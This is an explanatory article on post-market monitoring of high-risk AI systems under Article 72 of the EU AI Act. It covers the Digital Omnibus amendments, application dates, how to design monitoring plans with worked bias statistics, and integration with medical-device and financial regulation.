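# Article 72 of the EU AI Act: post-market monitoring of high-risk AI systems

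## What Article 72 requires, from when, and what became of the template

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI systems. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its parts start to apply on different dates. Its heaviest rules concern high-risk AI systems, which must meet a list of requirements before a company may sell them or put them to use. Article 72 then requires the company behind such a system to carry out post-market monitoring, which means collecting and analysing data about how the system performs in use, under a written plan, for as long as it is in service.

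*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote the third paragraph of Article 72 and postponed most of the surrounding rules on high-risk systems. It has been in force since 27 July 2026. Many web pages still show the older wording, with a deadline of 2 February 2026 that no longer exists. The *Article 72* page of the AI Act Service Desk, the Commission's help site, follows the consolidated version of 27 July 2026 and marks the amended paragraph.

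### Which systems, and whose duty

An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. Article 6(1) applies to a system that is a product, or a safety component of one, if an EU law listed in Annex I covers the product and requires an independent body to assess it before sale. AI in medical devices is the usual example. Article 6(2) applies to systems used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as biometric identification, recruitment, credit scoring or the administration of justice. Article 6(3) lets a provider treat an Annex III system as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, but the provider must document that assessment before the system goes on the market.

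The duty in Article 72 falls on the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system under its own authority in the course of its work. If a software firm builds a tool that ranks job applicants and a supermarket chain uses it to hire staff, the firm is the provider and the chain is the deployer. The firm has to do the monitoring, though the chain will hold much of the information the firm needs.

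National market surveillance authorities check AI systems on the market and can order corrections. For some systems, the AI Office, a body within the Commission, now does this instead. These are mainly systems built on a general-purpose AI model by the company that developed the model or another company in the same group, and systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. Exceptions include AI in Annex I products.

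The AI Act, including Article 72, applies directly to products under the laws listed in Section A of Annex I. Article 72 does not apply to products under the laws in Section B, such as those on civil aviation, because Article 2(2) applies only a few of the Act's articles to them. The Digital Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B, so Article 72 no longer applies directly to makers of AI-enabled machines. They will probably face similar requirements anyway, because the European Parliament and Council require the Commission to add health and safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect, among other provisions, Articles 72 and 73 of the AI Act. Those additions must apply by 2 August 2028.

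The same regulation also added Article 2(13), which lets the Commission limit particular duties for Section A products where a product law already gives equal or better protection. This power covers only the duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, so the Commission cannot use it to remove the post-market monitoring duty in Article 72. It could still reduce the requirements a provider has to monitor against, since most of them are in Articles 9 to 15.

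### The four paragraphs

**Paragraph 1** requires providers to establish and document a post-market monitoring system in a manner "proportionate to the nature of the AI technologies and the risks" of the AI system. The monitoring system is an organised activity rather than a piece of software. Its definition in Article 3(25), reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu in *Chapter IX*, covers all activities through which providers collect and review experience from the use of their AI systems to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. Because the duty is proportionate, a provider can do less for a simple, stable tool with limited consequences, but would struggle to justify light monitoring of a system that keeps learning or helps decide on someone's medical treatment.

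**Paragraph 2** contains most of the article's substantive requirements. The provider must "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse relevant data" on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. Because the provider has to seek out data, a mailbox for complaints would not be enough on its own. The data may come from deployers or other sources, and the article does not specify the mix.

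The paragraph also requires that the data allow the provider to evaluate whether the system still complies with Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act (Articles 8 to 15). Those articles cover risk management, the quality of training data, technical documentation, record-keeping, information for deployers, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The evaluation therefore covers more than technical performance. A provider that tracks only the error rate could miss that the people overseeing the system have stopped questioning its outputs, even though human oversight is one of the requirements. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how its system interacts with other AI systems. The Act does not explain when this is relevant, but an obvious case would be one system's output feeding directly into another's decision.

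The one exception to the obligation is "sensitive operational data" of deployers that are law-enforcement authorities. Article 3(38) of the Act defines this as data from preventing, detecting, investigating or prosecuting crime, where disclosing the data could jeopardise criminal proceedings. A provider that sells a biometric identification system to a police force still needs a monitoring system and a plan, but Article 72 gives it no ground to ask for material from live investigations. The provider may therefore have the least information about how its product behaves in some of the settings where errors are most harmful to people.

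**Paragraph 3** requires the monitoring system to be based on a monitoring plan, which forms part of the technical documentation under Annex IV. The provider draws up this documentation before the AI system reaches the market, so the plan must exist by then too. National authorities and assessment bodies use the documentation to judge compliance. The paragraph also tasks the Commission with adopting "guidance, including a template, on the post-market monitoring plan".

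**Paragraph 4** lets providers build the elements of Article 72 into a monitoring system and plan that a Section A product law already requires, provided the level of protection is equivalent. Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance have the same option for the systems in point 5 of Annex III, which include those for credit scoring.

### How the binding template became guidance

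The Act's original paragraph 3, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces on its page *Article 72*, required the Commission to adopt an implementing act with a template for the plan and a list of the elements to include. The template would have been binding, because an implementing act is secondary legislation. The paragraph prescribed the examination procedure, in which a committee of member-state representatives votes on the Commission's draft.

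On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed removing this obligation in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). Under the draft, the Commission would issue guidance on the plan, but the text set no date and did not mention a template. The deadline for the implementing act passed while the proposal was under negotiation. Later that month the Council Presidency consulted member states on a compromise text that set a date for the guidance, and the Council of the EU collected their replies in *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026).

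| Version of Article 72(3) | Instrument | Template | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Act, 2024 | Implementing act, after a committee vote | Yes, with a list of elements | 2 February 2026 |
| Commission proposal, November 2025 | Guidance | Not mentioned | None |
| Council Presidency text, February 2026 | Guidance | Not mentioned | 2 December 2027 |
| Final text, July 2026 | Guidance, "taking utmost account" of the AI Board's opinion | Yes | 2 September 2027 |

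In recital 41 of the final regulation, the European Parliament and Council explain why they dropped the binding template. They argue that the EU should impose harmonised conditions only where strictly necessary, and that providers have more room to fit their monitoring to their own organisation without a prescribed template. They also concede that providers need clarity about how to comply, and give this as the reason for guidance with "a voluntary template".

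It is harder to tell how much industry wanted this particular change. The European Commission reports that its 2025 consultations drew more than 1,300 responses, which generally favoured making the digital rules simpler to apply but differed somewhat on the more tailored measures. In the main text of the proposal, the Commission does not attribute a view on the monitoring template to anyone. Its savings estimate of roughly €297 million to €433 million covers the whole package.

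France made the fullest argument for keeping implementing acts. In its comments to the Council of the EU, it asked for the deletion of recital 41, which removed them. It argued that the committee procedure directly involves member states in decisions whose operational and budgetary consequences they mostly bear, and that early involvement is itself a form of simplification because it lowers the risk of divergent interpretations and later revisions. This is a fair point, since a company selling in several countries may well prefer one fixed form to a free choice that national authorities then judge differently. But France did not press the argument on Article 72 itself, where it accepted guidance, asked for the opinion of the AI Board (the body in which member states coordinate on the Act) to carry weight, and warned about the burden of monitoring on small companies.

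Austria wanted the Board involved too, arguing that the guidance would be of little use to providers unless the market surveillance authorities that later check the plans had helped set the criteria. It also wanted the Board to be able to request updates, since the advantage of guidance over an implementing act is that it is easy to revise. The final text includes the Board's opinion but not the right to request updates.

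Most of the other comments were about timing. Malta pointed out that guidance due on 2 December 2027 would arrive on the day the high-risk requirements start for Annex III systems, leaving providers no time to use it before they needed a plan. Malta, Denmark and Slovenia all asked for June 2027, and Malta noted that the original Act had allowed a gap of six months. The final date, 2 September 2027, is halfway between the two. It gives providers of Annex III systems three months with the template if the Commission is on time, though its record on the earlier deadline is a reason not to count on that.

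The template is in neither the November proposal nor the February compromise, so the negotiators must have restored it between the compromise and Parliament's vote of 16 June 2026. Paragraph 4, which the Digital Omnibus did not change, still describes providers as integrating the elements of Article 72 "using the template referred in paragraph 3", although recital 41 calls the template voluntary.

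Paragraph 4's mention of the template is probably left over from when the template was going to bind everyone. Under the Commission's November draft, it would have pointed to a template that did not exist. Read literally, the paragraph would require a medical-device maker that integrates its monitoring to use the template, while a company that builds a separate system could ignore it, which is an odd result for a provision meant to reduce burdens. The literal reading is still possible because a recital cannot overrule an article, but the Commission could settle the question with one sentence in its guidance. Until it does, a provider that integrates its monitoring can protect itself with little effort by showing where each heading of the template appears in its existing plan.

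The Commission does not appear to have published a draft of this template by early December 2026. In September 2025 it consulted on a different document, a form for incident reports under Article 73 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The two are easily confused, but the incident form is not a model for a monitoring plan.

### When the duty starts

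Article 72 applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general date of application, because it is in Chapter IX and nothing in the amended Article 113 postpones that chapter. The rules it supports, in Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, apply later. Under the amended Article 113(c), their start date is 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Those sections contain the classification rule in Article 6, the requirements for high-risk AI systems, and the main duties of providers and deployers.

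So one can argue that Article 72 already applies, and a comparison with the old wording supports that argument. The original Article 113(c) postponed "Article 6(1) and the corresponding obligations in this Regulation" to 2 August 2027. For AI in Annex I products, that phrase covered duties anywhere in the Act, including those in Article 72. The new point (c) names only three sections of one chapter. The European Commission's November draft of Article 111(2) also referred to the date of application of Chapter III "and corresponding obligations", but the final version omits that phrase. A lawyer could say that the legislators knew how to postpone the related duties and chose not to.

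Article 72 covers only high-risk AI systems, and in the European Commission's view no system legally counts as high-risk until Article 6 applies. The Commission took this position in *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a presentation to member states on 15 December 2025, when asked what the delay to Chapter III would mean for rules elsewhere in the Act. It added that duties outside the postponed sections "may already apply" but have no practical effect yet, because nobody is subject to them.

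This slide is from a working meeting, predates the final text by seven months, and uses Article 86 (a person's right to an explanation of certain decisions) as its example. Its reasoning also applies to Article 72, because the final regulation postpones the same three sections and Article 72 depends on them even more than Article 86 does. Article 72 requires providers to check compliance with requirements that do not apply yet, using a plan that is part of technical documentation they do not yet have to draw up. Malta assumed the same in its comments to the Council of the EU, treating 2 December 2027 as the day the plan becomes mandatory for Annex III systems.

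The two readings have the same practical effect for a provider. To enforce Article 72 today, an authority would first have to show that the system is high-risk, which it could only do under an article that does not yet apply. In practice, Article 72 therefore applies from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI in Section A products. It would still have been better to write this into Article 113. The claim that Article 72 has been "in application" since August 2026 is defensible but has no consequences for now.

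### Systems already on the market

Many existing systems will still be exempt from the duty when those dates arrive. Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to high-risk AI systems that were on the market or in service before Chapter III starts to apply only if their design changes significantly from that date on. Article 111(2) refers to one date, but Article 113 sets two, so the sensible reading is that each category of system has its own date.

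Recital 39 ties the exemption to the date when the first unit of a given type and model lawfully reached the EU market. Later units of the same type and model are also exempt, without additional obligations or certification, as long as the design stays the same. A company that first sells a credit-scoring system in October 2027 could therefore sell it unchanged to new banks in 2029 without ever setting up monitoring under Article 72. A competitor that launches a near-identical product in January 2028 would have to monitor it from the first day. The rule gives providers a reason to launch before the deadline and then leave the design alone, even though the law is meant to make them learn from use and correct the problems they find.

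The exemption ends when a system undergoes a significant change in design, and the provider must then comply in full, including with the conformity assessment. Recital 177 of the original Act treats "significant change" as equivalent in substance to "substantial modification", which the Act defines, roughly, as a change that the provider did not foresee in its initial assessment and that affects compliance with the requirements or alters the intended purpose. How this applies to constantly revised software is unclear. A system that its provider retrains every few months may not stay exempt for long, but not every retraining changes the design. In November 2025, the European Commission said it was preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

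The main exception is for high-risk AI systems intended for use by public authorities. Their providers and deployers must take the necessary steps to comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design has changed. For example, a company that in 2026 sold a benefits agency a system for assessing claims will need a monitoring plan for it by then. Article 111(1) has separate rules for AI components of the EU's own large-scale IT systems in areas such as borders and asylum.

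## Writing the plan and running the monitoring

Much of the material for a monitoring plan comes from other work the Act requires of the same provider.

### Where the plan fits

Point 9 of Annex IV requires the technical documentation to include the plan and a detailed description of how the provider evaluates the system's performance after sale. Article 17(1)(h) requires the provider's quality management system (its written policies and procedures for staying compliant) to cover setting up, running and maintaining the monitoring. Because each AI system has its own technical documentation but the quality management system covers the whole company, a firm with five high-risk products would normally have five plans and one set of monitoring procedures.

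Risk management has to continue for the system's whole life, and Article 9(2)(c) requires the provider to use its monitoring data to evaluate new risks. Suppose a provider assumed before launch that its CV-screening tool would rarely misread scanned documents, but the logs show that it does so every day. The provider then has to revise its estimate and decide whether its safeguards are still good enough. If nobody compares the monitoring results with the risk assessment, the provider breaches Article 9, even if its data collection is good.

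Providers can now use a European standard for quality management, EN 18286:2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced in July that CEN and CENELEC had published it. The name "prEN 18286" refers to the earlier draft. The Commission cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Using it is voluntary, but a provider that follows a cited standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

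CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft standard from October 2025, has a separate clause on post-market monitoring, next to clauses on changes to the system and on serious incidents. Article 72 requires providers to collect data "systematically" without explaining the word. The draft defines "systematic" as pursuing defined objectives in a planned, step-by-step manner, so a provider that simply stores whatever comes in would not meet the definition. The published text may differ from the draft. Before relying on the standard for Article 72, a provider should also check Annex ZA, which sets out the parts of the Act that the standard aims to cover.

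### What to write while there is no template

The Act specifies what the monitoring must achieve but gives almost no detail on how to do it. The provider must be able to check every requirement in Articles 8 to 15, but no article sets a metric, threshold, sample size or reporting interval for this. Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2021), in *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, found the same weakness in the Commission's first draft of the Act and asked for vague concepts to be turned into verifiable criteria. They treated monitoring as a form of auditing and raised three questions that are still useful for testing a draft plan: what the provider is evaluating, against which metrics, and who is responsible for what.

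The provider can start from some numbers it already needs under other articles. Article 9(8) requires it to test the system before sale against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance, and Article 15(3) requires it to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. If the plan uses the same measures, the provider can compare performance in use with what it promised. The measures in the table are suggestions for an invented CV-screening tool and don't come from the Act.

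| Requirement | Possible measure | Source of data |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Art. 9) | Reported harms that the risk assessment does not list | Complaints, employers' reports |
| Data governance (Art. 10) | Ratio of shortlisting rates between groups; share of CVs in formats or languages rare in the training data | Logs, counts from employers |
| Technical documentation (Art. 11) | Match between the version in use and the documented one | Release records |
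| Record-keeping (Art. 12) | Share of rankings with a complete log entry | Logs |
| Information for deployers (Art. 13) | Uses that the instructions rule out | Support requests, employer surveys |
| Human oversight (Art. 14) | How often recruiters depart from the ranking | Logs |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Art. 15) | Agreement with expert reviewers; resistance to instructions hidden in a CV | Samples, tests |

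Each measure then needs a threshold, a review interval and a person in charge. The right interval depends on how quickly harm could build up and how long it takes to gather enough cases. A provider can check for missing log entries every day, but comparing two groups of applicants at a small employer may take months. The law is firmer on responsibility. Article 17(1)(m) requires an accountability framework for management and other staff, which the plan can apply by naming the role that reviews each measure.

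Medical-device makers have written such plans for years. In draft guidance, the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG, 2024) expects a plan to state what the manufacturer monitors, how often and by which methods, and to make clear why it chose those methods. According to RAPS's *MDCG outlines postmarket surveillance expectations*, the group also wants top management to hear how well the monitoring works.

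The plan should also specify in advance what happens when a measure crosses its threshold. Otherwise the people who would have to pay for a correction can decide, after seeing the result, whether it counts. Two levels are often enough. The first starts an investigation within a set number of days, and the second, for more serious cases, brings in somebody with the power to restrict or stop the system. *ARC-2* (2026), a proposal for meeting Article 72 in autonomous robotics, adds a procedure for a safe transition after a trigger has fired, since stopping a machine in mid-movement can itself be dangerous. Software providers may need something similar, because a hospital that suddenly loses its triage tool immediately needs another way to sort patients.

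### How the data reaches the provider

The most regular source of monitoring data is the system's own log. Article 12 requires a high-risk AI system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The stated purposes are to facilitate post-market monitoring, to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to help deployers monitor the system. CEN's draft logging standard, *prEN 18229-1* (2026), has separate clauses on the events to record for each purpose.

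The Act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, where they include the period of each use and the people who verified the result. Other providers decide what to log, and they should choose their measures first. For example, the provider of a CV-screening tool cannot calculate how often recruiters override it unless the logs record their decisions. A useful entry for such a tool would hold the time, the job, the software version, the score, the candidate's position in the ranking and the recruiter's decision.

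Who holds the logs depends on how the provider delivers the system. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26(6) places a similar duty on deployers for the logs they control. A provider that runs its tool as an online service will usually have the logs. If customers install the tool on their own servers, they have the logs, and neither article gives the provider a right to a copy.

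Article 26(5), which *The Law of Stop* (2026) quotes in part, also requires deployers to monitor the system's operation "on the basis of the instructions for use" and, "where relevant", to inform the provider in accordance with Article 72. It does not define "relevant" or specify how often or in what form deployers should report. But the provider writes the instructions for use, so it can state there what deployers should watch for and report. A contract is safer still, because the provider can enforce it and use it to set an agreed file format and monthly reporting date. These terms are much easier to negotiate before the sale than after something has gone wrong.

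Complaints can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure. The CEN draft defines a complaint as a statement that the system breaks a regulatory requirement or has caused or is causing harm, and it does not limit who can make one. A rejected job applicant could therefore complain about a screening tool. Most applicants have never heard of the company that made it and will write to the employer, so the plan needs a way for employers to pass complaints on.

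The provider can also produce its own data by testing the tool. It might run the same few hundred CVs through the tool every week, or submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's first name. These tests don't need customers' permission, and they quickly show whether the tool itself has changed. But the provider learns little from them about how the tool treats applicants whose CVs are unlike the test CVs.

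### Where the data runs out

Even a cooperative deployer lacks some of the data that monitoring needs. An employer may learn within a year whether the people it hired do well, but it never learns how the people it rejected would have done. Its hiring records therefore won't show whether the tool is rejecting good candidates. One remedy is to have experienced recruiters assess a random sample of rejected applications without seeing the tool's scores. This costs money and measures agreement with recruiters, who have biases of their own, but it provides some evidence about the rejected group.

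Lenders do learn the outcome for customers who get a loan, but only later. If a bank counts a loan as failed when the borrower defaults within twelve months, the provider needs the original score a year later, and a log kept only for the six-month minimum would already be gone. The plan should therefore base the retention period on how long outcomes take to appear, as far as data protection law permits.

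Data protection law limits what the provider can collect. A provider that hosts a tool for employers usually handles applicants' personal data, such as CVs, on the employers' behalf, and may need a separate legal basis to use the same data for its own monitoring. It can argue that Article 72 creates a legal obligation to do so, but the article does not specify which personal data this would justify using. Using data on characteristics such as ethnic origin or disability is harder to justify because EU law gives it special protection. The AI Act allows providers to process such data exceptionally, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and with strict safeguards. Many routine checks do not require individual records. To compare shortlisting rates between two groups, the provider needs from each employer only the number of applicants and the number shortlisted in each group. Even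 these counts can identify someone if a group has only one or two members.

Interaction with other AI systems makes it harder to find the cause of a problem. Another company's system may choose who sees the job advertisement, and a third system may score shortlisted candidates' video interviews. If fewer women reach the interview stage, the CV-screening tool may be at fault, or the advertisement may have reached fewer of them. The provider cannot monitor the other companies' products, but it can ask employers which systems they connect to its own, record when those connections change, and check whether the mix of applications has shifted.

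### What proportionality changes in practice

A provider might train a small statistical model once on past records and sell it to colleges for ranking applicants to vocational courses. Because the model doesn't change between versions, any change in results must come from the applicants, the data that colleges enter or the way staff use the ranking. The monitoring plan could be a few pages long and have the provider compare incoming data with the training data at each intake, review outcomes once a year and repeat its full tests only when it releases a new version.

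A provider that builds the same product on another company's general-purpose AI model has a harder task, because the supplier can update the model at any time, and the same application may then get a different score from one day to the next. This provider should keep using one model version if the supplier allows it, record the version with every result, and run a set of test cases before accepting an update. It should also run the tests between known updates, in case the supplier changes the model without notice. Article 25(4) requires a written agreement with suppliers of components on the information and technical access the provider needs. The provider can use this agreement to ask for advance notice of updates and the option of returning to the old version.

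Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) examine how much a provider can learn from its supplier in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*. They developed a checklist with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, where six of the fifteen authors work. The checklist turns Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into guiding questions for a recruitment system with five stages, from extracting the text of a CV to the recruiter's final decision. A third party's general-purpose model handles several stages. The questions on point 9 of Annex IV concern how the provider detects drift (a gradual change in data or results), how findings get back into risk management, and what deployers contribute.

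Punzi and colleagues conclude that the provider may be unable to get the technical information it needs to demonstrate compliance, both before launch and during use, although it remains legally responsible. The missing information is probably less of a problem for monitoring than for the documentation before launch. A provider can measure changes in its shortlists without knowing how the supplier trained the model, though it may struggle to explain or fix them.

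*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes a case in which the provider controls the model but still loses track of it. A hospital uses an AI system to sort emergency patients into high and low priority. A respiratory disease then brings in many more older patients than the system's developers had planned for. The provider retrains the model every night for about a month, adds fairness constraints and introduces a new kind of explanation, while the hospital's own engineers make further changes outside the provider's direct oversight. Accuracy stays stable, but a review of patient charts finds that the explanations are no longer useful for discussing decisions with families.

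Monitoring only accuracy would have triggered no alert here. The case also suggests that deployers should have to report their own technical changes. Ferrario uses a simplified version of the case to support a conceptual argument, and Punzi and colleagues leave empirical evaluation of their checklist to future work. Both papers help a provider decide what to put in a plan, but neither measures how well any plan catches problems in a deployed system.

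Under Article 72, as published on the AI Act Service Desk, monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and its risks; the text does not mention company size. Size does affect other duties. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) notes that the Digital Omnibus simplified documentation duties for small and mid-cap companies, and Article 17(2) adapts quality management to the size of the provider. A company of ten people that sells a risky, frequently updated system can therefore shorten its paperwork, but it still has to monitor that system closely.

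### A worked example: one alert, many employers

In an invented example, a provider sells many employers a CV-screening tool that handles 12,000 applications a month, half from group A and half from group B. At validation it shortlisted 20% of group A and 18% of group B, a ratio of 0.90. The plan sets an alert at 0.80. This threshold matches the "four-fifths" rule of thumb in US employment guidelines and does not come from the Act.

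One month the rate for group B drops to 15%, while group A stays at 20%. The ratio is now 0.75 and the alert goes off. To see whether chance could explain the gap between the groups, the provider runs a two-proportion test, which divides the gap by the amount of random variation one would expect if the two groups had the same underlying rate:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the overall rate, which is 2,100 out of 12,000, or 17.5%. The gap is 0.05 and the expected variation is about 0.0069, so z is about 7.2. That is far beyond the conventional threshold of about 2 for treating a gap as unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence is slightly weaker than this suggests, because the test assumes that all applications are independent and some people apply to several employers.

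One employer in this example received 160 applications from each group that month. The tool shortlisted 32 people from group A and 24 from group B, so the rates were again 20% and 15%.

| | All employers | One employer |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants per group | 6,000 | 160 |
| Shortlisted, A and B | 1,200 and 900 | 32 and 24 |
| Ratio | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| z | 7.2 | 1.2 |
| Approximate 95% range for the true ratio | 0.69 to 0.81 | 0.46 to 1.21 |
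| Chance of an alert in a month if the true rates are still 20% and 18% | Below 0.1% | About 30% |

The employer cannot tell whether the tool has a problem, because its figures are compatible with anything from a severe disadvantage for group B to a modest advantage. It would need about 900 applicants per group, nearly six months of data, for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size. Applying the 0.80 alert to each employer separately would not help. If all customers were this size, there would be about 37, and around eleven would set off a false alarm in any normal month.

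Only the provider can combine the figures, which is a strong practical reason for Article 72 to place the duty on the provider. But pooling needs some care, because the combined rates can trigger an alert even when no employer's shortlisting has changed. Suppose that half the employers shortlist 30% of all applicants and the other half 10%, and that each treats both groups identically. If group A applies equally to both kinds of employer and 40% of group B applies to those that shortlist 30%, the overall rates are 20% for group A and 18% for group B, as at validation. If that 40% falls to 25%, group B's overall rate drops to 15% and the alert goes off.

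The provider should therefore compare the groups within each employer first, ideally within each type of job, and then combine those comparisons. This also makes it easier to spot a single employer whose very poor ratio is hidden in the total. Combining the figures makes sense only if the employers are using what is effectively the same system. Ferrario points out that the Act gives no test for when two copies or configurations count as the same, so it can be unclear whether monitoring results from one apply to another. For the CV-screening tool, the provider could start by pooling data only from employers that run the same model version with similar settings, provided the log records both.

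## Using a monitoring system that product or financial law already requires

Some providers already collect data on their products after sale because another EU law requires it. A company that sells AI for reading X-rays, for example, has to do so under the rules on medical devices. Article 72(4) lets such a company either add the AI Act's elements to its existing monitoring system and plan or keep two separate systems.

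### Who has the choice

For products, the text on the AI Act Service Desk offers this choice only if the product falls under a Section A law and a monitoring system and plan are "already established under that legislation". Section A lists eleven laws now that machinery has been removed, covering products such as toys, lifts and radio equipment. Most of them, including the one on toys, require much less than a monitoring plan, typically sample tests and a register of complaints where the risks justify them. The choice therefore matters mainly to makers of medical devices and in vitro diagnostics (tests on samples such as blood), whose regulations do require a plan.

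Financial institutions have the same choice if EU financial services law regulates their internal governance, but only for systems under point 5 of Annex III. The relevant systems are those used for credit scoring and for pricing life and health insurance. The institution must also be the provider. A bank that develops its own credit-scoring system can include the monitoring in its existing controls. If it buys the system from a software company, that company is the provider and normally cannot use this option. The option also doesn't cover a CV-screening tool that a bank builds itself, because recruitment is in point 4.

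### What "equivalent" leaves open

A combined system must achieve "an equivalent level of protection", which the Act does not define. The natural reading is that it should catch the problems that a separate system built for Article 72 would have caught. The existing system does not have to meet that standard on its own, since the provider is supposed to add what is missing.

Whether an existing system reviews data often enough is a matter of judgement. A device maker might review its surveillance data once a year, which can be enough for a device that never changes. But if the device runs on a model that the company updates every month, a yearly review could miss eleven versions, and it would be hard to argue that this gives an equivalent level of protection.

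Nobody separately approves the combination. The notified body (the independent organisation that assesses a product before sale) will see the plan in the technical documentation, and the market surveillance authority can judge it independently later. For medical devices, that authority is normally the one that already supervises them, so a single plan is practical for both the provider and the authority.

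### Medical devices

The Medical Device Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2017/745, sorts devices into classes from I (lowest risk) to III. MDCG 2025-6, a set of questions and answers endorsed jointly by the MDCG and the AI Board, explains that an AI device is high-risk under the AI Act if a notified body has to assess it (MDCG, 2025). That covers classes IIa, IIb and III and a few class I devices. It excludes AI that a hospital makes and uses only in-house, so Article 72 does not apply to those systems. The document is not binding, and it predates the Digital Omnibus, so its references to a binding template and to August 2027 are out of date.

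Medical device law uses the term "post-market surveillance" for this monitoring. Article 83 of the Medical Device Regulation requires a surveillance system, and Article 84 requires a plan with the contents listed in Annex III. Makers of class I devices must write a report under Article 85. Makers of higher-class devices must instead write a periodic safety update report under Article 86, at least every year for classes IIb and III and at least every two years for class IIa.

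| | Medical Device Regulation | AI Act | What the maker adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Proportionate to the risk class and suited to the type of device | Proportionate to the AI technology and its risks | Reasons that take account of the model, such as how often it changes |
| Data | Active, systematic collection on quality, performance and safety over the device's lifetime | Active, systematic collection on performance over the system's lifetime | Logs and reports from deployers |
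| Purpose | Keeping the benefit-risk assessment and clinical evaluation current; spotting the need for corrections | Checking compliance with Articles 8 to 15 | Measures for those articles |
| Plan | Data sources, methods, indicators and thresholds | A plan within the technical documentation | AI measures and thresholds in the same plan |
| Regular report | Periodic safety update report for class IIa and above | None | Nothing, though the report is a convenient place for AI results |
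| Other AI systems | No separate heading | Analysis of interaction, where relevant | A record of connected systems and their updates |

Annex III of the Medical Device Regulation is far more specific than Article 72. It requires the manufacturer to use complaints, specialist literature and public information about similar devices, and to set out how it will detect a statistically significant rise in incidents. The manufacturer has therefore already decided many points that the AI Act leaves to the provider.

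The MDCG describes interaction with other AI systems as the "major monitoring change" that the AI Act brings. This probably understates the difference. In the same document, the MDCG notes that device law does not explicitly address AI-specific risks and that the AI Act also covers risks to fundamental rights. It also expects logs to help manufacturers find bias that they missed before launch. Checking for all of this once a device is in use is new work for many manufacturers.

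A hypothetical tool flags suspected strokes on brain scans, and its surveillance plan sets an alert if it catches fewer than 90% of confirmed strokes. In one year it catches 915 out of 1,000 (91.5%), so there is no alert, but it catches 475 of 500 strokes in men (95%) and only 440 of 500 in women (88%). The test used for the CV-screening example gives a z of about 4, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The device's benefit may still clearly outweigh its risks, which is the main question in device law. The AI Act also requires the manufacturer to ask whether its training data represented women well enough and whether the tool puts them at a disadvantage. A careful manufacturer might already break down its results by sex, since the MDCG wants clinical data to reveal groups for which a model underperforms, but a combined plan should make this a fixed check.

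The same tool shows why interaction with other systems matters. If the hospital first uses another company's AI to remove noise from the scans, an update to that software could change the images enough to make the stroke tool miss more cases, even though the stroke tool itself hasn't changed. Its manufacturer would see the drop in detection but might look for the cause in the wrong place unless the plan requires a record of connected systems.

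The MDCG warns that a "user" in device law is different from a "deployer" in the AI Act. The user is the doctor or patient who handles the device, while the deployer of a hospital's tool is usually the hospital. A manufacturer will not get the hospital's server logs from a complaint form for doctors, or learn from it that the hospital has changed the tool's settings, so the combined plan also needs a contact at the hospital.

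### Banks and insurers

Financial law has no direct counterpart to the device surveillance plan. For credit scoring, the closest material is in the European Banking Authority's 2020 guidelines on loan origination and monitoring, under which banks should keep checking the outputs of automated credit models and fix problems. In November 2025 the authority reported finding no significant contradictions between the AI Act and EU banking and payments law, but this doesn't show that a bank's existing controls amount to the "system and plan" in Article 72(4).

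A bank's model checks are also designed mainly to protect the bank. They test whether a score predicts defaults, and a score can do that well while treating one group of applicants unfairly. The bank would have to add measures for bias, human oversight and the other requirements, much as a device maker does. Article 17(4) of the AI Act supports this, because it accepts compliance with financial governance rules as enough for most of the quality management system but not for post-market monitoring.

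Insurers have less guidance. The European insurance authority, EIOPA, published an opinion on AI governance in August 2025, but it concerns systems that are not high-risk. It is also unclear which firms count as financial institutions. Ireland asked for a definition in its February 2026 comments to the Council of the EU and suggested a list of the relevant laws, similar to Annex I. The final regulation has no such definition, so a lender that may fall outside EU financial regulation should not assume that it can use the option.

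### Machinery

The Digital Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, moved machinery from Section A to Section B. In recital 42, the legislators argue that the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act might overlap and that the sector needs simpler rules. The move affects AI that is high-risk because it is a safety component of a machine, or a machine itself. EUROGIP, a French occupational-risk body, explains in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* that a manufacturer in principle no longer needs one conformity assessment for the AI component under the AI Act and another for the whole machine.

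The change doesn't cover every AI system in a factory. Software that allocates tasks to workers based on their behaviour is high-risk under Annex III, and its provider remains subject to Article 72 even if the software also runs on a machine.

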